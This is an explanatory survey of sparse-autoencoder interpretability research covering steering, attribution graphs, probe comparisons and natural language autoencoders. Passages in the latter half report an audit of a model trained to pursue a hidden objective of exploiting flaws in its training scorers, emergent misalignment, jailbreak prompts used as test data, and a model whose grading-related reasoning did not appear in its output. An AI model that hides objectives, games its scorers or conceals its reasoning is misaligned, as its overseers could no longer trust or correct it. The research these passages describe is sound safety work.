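A direction can change a model's output even if the model never uses it. Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first is 1 when the text is in French and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, and a high value there makes the model reply in French. On ordinary text, though, the second is always 0, because a different mechanism normally determines the reply's language.

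A latent that reads and writes the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ also fires on French text. Adding the direction to an English prompt's activation raises the second number to 0.71, so the model replies in French. Ablating the latent on a French prompt moves the activation from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, -0.5)$, which may also change the reply. The latent can therefore pass all three tests even though the model never uses this layer's information about French.

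The problem is that both interventions move the second number to values it never takes on ordinary text. If the change were restricted to directions in which ordinary activations vary, only the first number would change, and that has no effect. An accurate decoder direction would avoid the problem because it would lie along the first axis, but hedging or a low L0 can tilt it away from that axis.

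Ablating a single latent can also have no effect even when the model uses the variable it carries. This can happen when another latent carries the same variable and later layers need only one of the two. Researchers can test for this by ablating all the related latents together.

Ablating a feature on ordinary prompts is usually better evidence that the model uses it than steering is, because ablation tests whether the output depends on a value the model itself produced. Steering mainly shows that the output could depend on the feature's direction. A specific effect is also more convincing than a large one, since almost any large enough change to an activation will disrupt the output.

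### Steering, circuits and audits

The best-known example of steering comes from 2024, when Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. A random change of that size would be very unlikely to produce such a specific effect, so the later layers evidently treat this direction as related to the bridge. But that value is far outside the latent's normal range, so the experiment shows little about how the model uses the direction in ordinary text.

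Feature circuits are closer to ordinary use. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues looked for the latents behind particular behaviours, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so they estimated each latent's effect on an output measure $m$ from a gradient:

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the latent's value on the prompt and $a'$ is its value on a contrasting prompt, for example one with a plural subject instead of a singular one. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all latents. The estimate can be poor for large changes, so the effects of important latents still have to be measured by intervening on them.

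Marks and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied partly on gender. People inspected the latents that influenced the classifier and picked out those related to gender. Ablating these latents made the classifier depend more on profession. An ordinary probe for gender would have needed examples that separate gender from profession, which the training data didn't contain.

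Attribution graphs extend this approach to a single prompt. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built them with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a later activation from an earlier one instead of reconstructing their input. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the results. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the line that ends in "rabbit". Further interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. For $36 + 59$, one unit represented a final digit of 5 and another a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and together they gave 95.

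Both methods include the reconstruction errors as nodes in the graph. Without them, the graph would describe a less accurate copy of the model. But an error node has no description, so any influence that passes through it is unexplained. If labelled units contribute 7 to a logit of 10 and error nodes contribute 3, the graph explains at most 70% of that logit. A graph can therefore account for the output exactly and still leave an important step unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

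Dictionaries have also helped in audits. In 2025 Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please the systems that scored it in training, including by exploiting their known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them had access to the weights and training data, as well as sparse autoencoders, and found it. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The audit shows that the dictionaries were useful to experts, but not how much they contributed, because the successful teams had several other advantages.

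The evidence that a model uses a feature is stronger for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared latents before and after such training and found one associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text. Raising it made a normal model misbehave, and lowering it made a misaligned model behave better. Nobody had to guess in advance that fictional characters would be relevant. But a dictionary may not be necessary to control the behaviour once it is known. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction for emergent misalignment by subtracting average activations, and removing it also reduced the bad behaviour.

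### Comparisons with linear probes

Most of these successes lack a fair comparison with a simpler method. Four groups made such comparisons in early 2025, and the dictionaries performed worse in most of them.

A dictionary's latents are computed from the activation, so they can't contain any information about a concept that the activation lacks. With unlimited labelled data, the best classifier on the activation would therefore detect the concept at least as well as the best classifier on the latents. A dictionary can help only if its latents make a good classifier easier to find when the data are scarce or misleading.

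Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page, and took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They compared sparse probes on 16 or 128 dictionary latents with logistic regression on the activation and four other standard classifiers. In separate experiments, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, flipped up to half of the labels, or changed the kind of text between training and testing.

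With so many datasets, dictionary probes would win on some by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best validation score for each task, first without the dictionary probes and then with them. Under normal conditions, a dictionary probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding dictionary probes slightly lowered the average test score. They gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. With flipped labels or a new kind of text, validation scores couldn't be trusted, so the researchers compared a dictionary probe directly with logistic regression, which generally did better.

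An earlier test at Anthropic had found a small advantage for dictionary probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the dictionary probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from several tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results in the project repeatedly favoured dictionaries until the researchers found a stronger baseline.

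One of their examples helps explain the poor results on new kinds of text. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When they translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase. Someone who labeled the latent from its English examples would have made the label too general.

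In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more practical test: detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others, drawn from jailbreaks and datasets left out of training. A linear probe was almost perfect even on these unfamiliar examples, with an AUROC of 0.999. No single latent could fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap.

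They also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions to test whether information was missing or the latents were poorly chosen. Using reconstructions from the original Gemma Scope dictionary lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe wrongly ranked about 5% of pairs of positive and negative examples, compared with about 0.1% for a probe on the original activations. The reconstruction had lost information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

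The dictionary did help the linear probe to some extent. While looking at latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before comparing the methods, so the linear probe couldn't learn them. They still concluded that dictionaries were unlikely to transform interpretability, and lowered the priority of further research on them.

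However, a linear probe doesn't always generalise well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that show whether a chat version of Gemma 2 can answer a question. On the kind of reading-comprehension questions used to select them, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and a linear probe was about 90% accurate. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. One latent matched the probe on a similar set of questions, but the probe did badly on questions about celebrities.

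The dictionary contained better latents for some of these datasets, but searching with the original questions missed them. Using more latents improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues therefore blame both the search and the dictionary's training. Absorption, which makes latents miss cases, may also contribute.

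### Comparisons on steering

Good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 chat models. The concepts came from published labels of Gemma Scope latents, which should have favoured the dictionaries. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain each concept, and ordinary answers from the Gemma models were the texts without it. Each concept had 144 examples for training and about 72 for testing. For the tests, GPT-4o-mini also wrote texts that used a key word in a different sense, to catch methods that only recognise words.

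For steering, each method had to make the model mention the concept while answering an unrelated request. A judge model gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so a zero on any of the three gives zero overall. The average results were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
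| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. It beat the dictionaries at both detection and steering, although prompting was by far the best way to steer. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the dictionary latents. Its weights only have to separate two classes, and moving activations along a direction that does this well may not change the model's output.

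Much of the detection gap came from the labels. Using training examples instead of labels to choose a latent raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words, without looking at the model's activations, gave an AUROC of 0.914. An AUROC above 0.9 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a latent captures anything beyond vocabulary.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrates dictionaries as a steering method. They matched latents to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. For several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA but not as well as prompting.

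LoRA's score isn't directly comparable, because it was measured on the original AxBench concepts. Tags such as "baseball" may be easier to steer towards than the labels of random latents, and prompting also scored higher on the tags. The selection of latents matters too, because Jørgensen and Hansen started with latents that matched some tag, whereas a practitioner usually starts with a concept and may find no suitable latent.

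They chose latents mainly by when the latents fire, but also filtered them by their effect on the output. Their more interesting result is that removing this filter made only a modest difference, so latents that closely track a topic can often steer a model towards it. Detection alone would not show this. The control was randomly chosen latents, which are harder to beat than random directions.

### Dictionaries as a way to discover concepts

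Peng and colleagues think most of these negative results come from using dictionaries for tasks that don't suit them. Detection and steering start from a concept the researcher already knows, so a labelled dataset or a prompt will usually work. A dictionary is more useful for finding out which concepts matter.

Their main example is work by Rajiv Movva and colleagues on what makes people click on headlines. They trained a dictionary on vectors that represent whole headlines, selected the latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly or using older methods such as topic models, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful. Other researchers have used the same approach to compare model versions. In one case, they found that a larger model was better than a smaller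 one at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

The argument is attractive because researchers can check a discovery without the dictionary. If a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about protests attract clicks, they can label the headlines for protests directly and test the hypothesis on those labels. A latent that misses half of the protest headlines would be a bad detector but could still lead them to the right hypothesis. For the same reason, a successful discovery is little evidence that the latent was accurate. In the headline study, a discovery is also about readers rather than about what a language model uses.

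The division between known and unknown concepts isn't entirely clean. Finding a flaw in a dataset is a kind of discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues did it with and without dictionaries. They first noticed through a latent that texts written by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop, while human texts tended to end in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe, trained to tell the two kinds of text apart, on 2.8 million tokens of other text. It responded most to punctuation, which led to the same conclusion. However, a dictionary can separately list clues that a probe may combine into one direction.

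A newer method competes with dictionaries at discovering what a model represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of latents with a paragraph of text. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes an explanation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the explanations are uninformative at first and become more informative as reconstruction improves.

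Both copies first train on summaries of text, which brings the explained variance to 30 or 40%. The main training raises it to 60 to 80%. The first stage also helps keep the explanations readable, since the reconstruction objective alone could be met with any code that the two copies shared.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations suggested that the model kept representing the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the explanations showed reasoning about how the model's work would be graded that did not appear in its output.

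To test whether an explanation describes something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The explanation of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words to match, reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is decent evidence that the model uses its plan for the rhyme. They didn't claim that this method steers the model better than existing ones.

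The method's explanations often include false details. For example, an explanation of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text doesn't mention. The general themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. A latent's label can also be misleading, but a researcher can check it against the many texts on which the latent fires.

Bricken and colleagues' worry about strong encoders also applies here, because the encoder is an entire language model. If the encoder writes that the user is probably a nurse, the target model may have represented that conclusion, or the encoder may have inferred it from other clues in the activation. Showing that the target model uses the conclusion requires an intervention, as it does for a latent.

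For auditing one puzzling response, readable text is probably the better starting point, because researchers don't have to interpret a list of latents or hope that the dictionary includes the right one. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with natural language autoencoders found the cause more often than agents with baseline tools, and could succeed without the training data. Dictionaries are still better for searching large collections of text. Computing all the latents for one activation takes little more than a matrix multiplication, and the results are numbers that researchers can count and compare. Writing a paragraph about every activation takes far more compute. Peng and colleagues are therefore right that dictionaries are better suited to discovery than to detection, but the comparison with probes no longer shows that dictionaries are the best tool for discovery.

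### What usefulness shows about structure

A probe on a dictionary's latents could perform worse than a linear probe on the activation even if the dictionary matched the model's features perfectly. Suppose harmful intent depends on the equally weighted sum of 100 independent features. A probe limited to 20 of the matching latents would have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ with that sum, while a linear probe on the activation could use all 100 features. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the true features might help only slightly with probing. Smith and colleagues also point out that a perfect dictionary would represent misleading clues as clearly as the correct ones.

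A dictionary can also be useful when its directions are wrong. In the merged dictionary from the earlier example, the second latent detects B perfectly. Steering with it would add A as well, but the result might look right because B never occurs without A. On a real model, Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary kept close to random directions could edit facts about cities as well as a trained one could.

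The probe on reconstructions shows that Gemma Scope's dictionary leaves out information about harmful intent that a linear probe can read from the model's activations. This is evidence that the dictionary is incomplete, regardless of the merits of sparse probing. The poor scores of single latents are weaker evidence, because the model may have no single feature for harmful intent.

Interventions can likewise support one claim about a latent while undermining another. For example, when Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent, they found good evidence that the model used part of the latent's direction, but they also showed that the label was incomplete.
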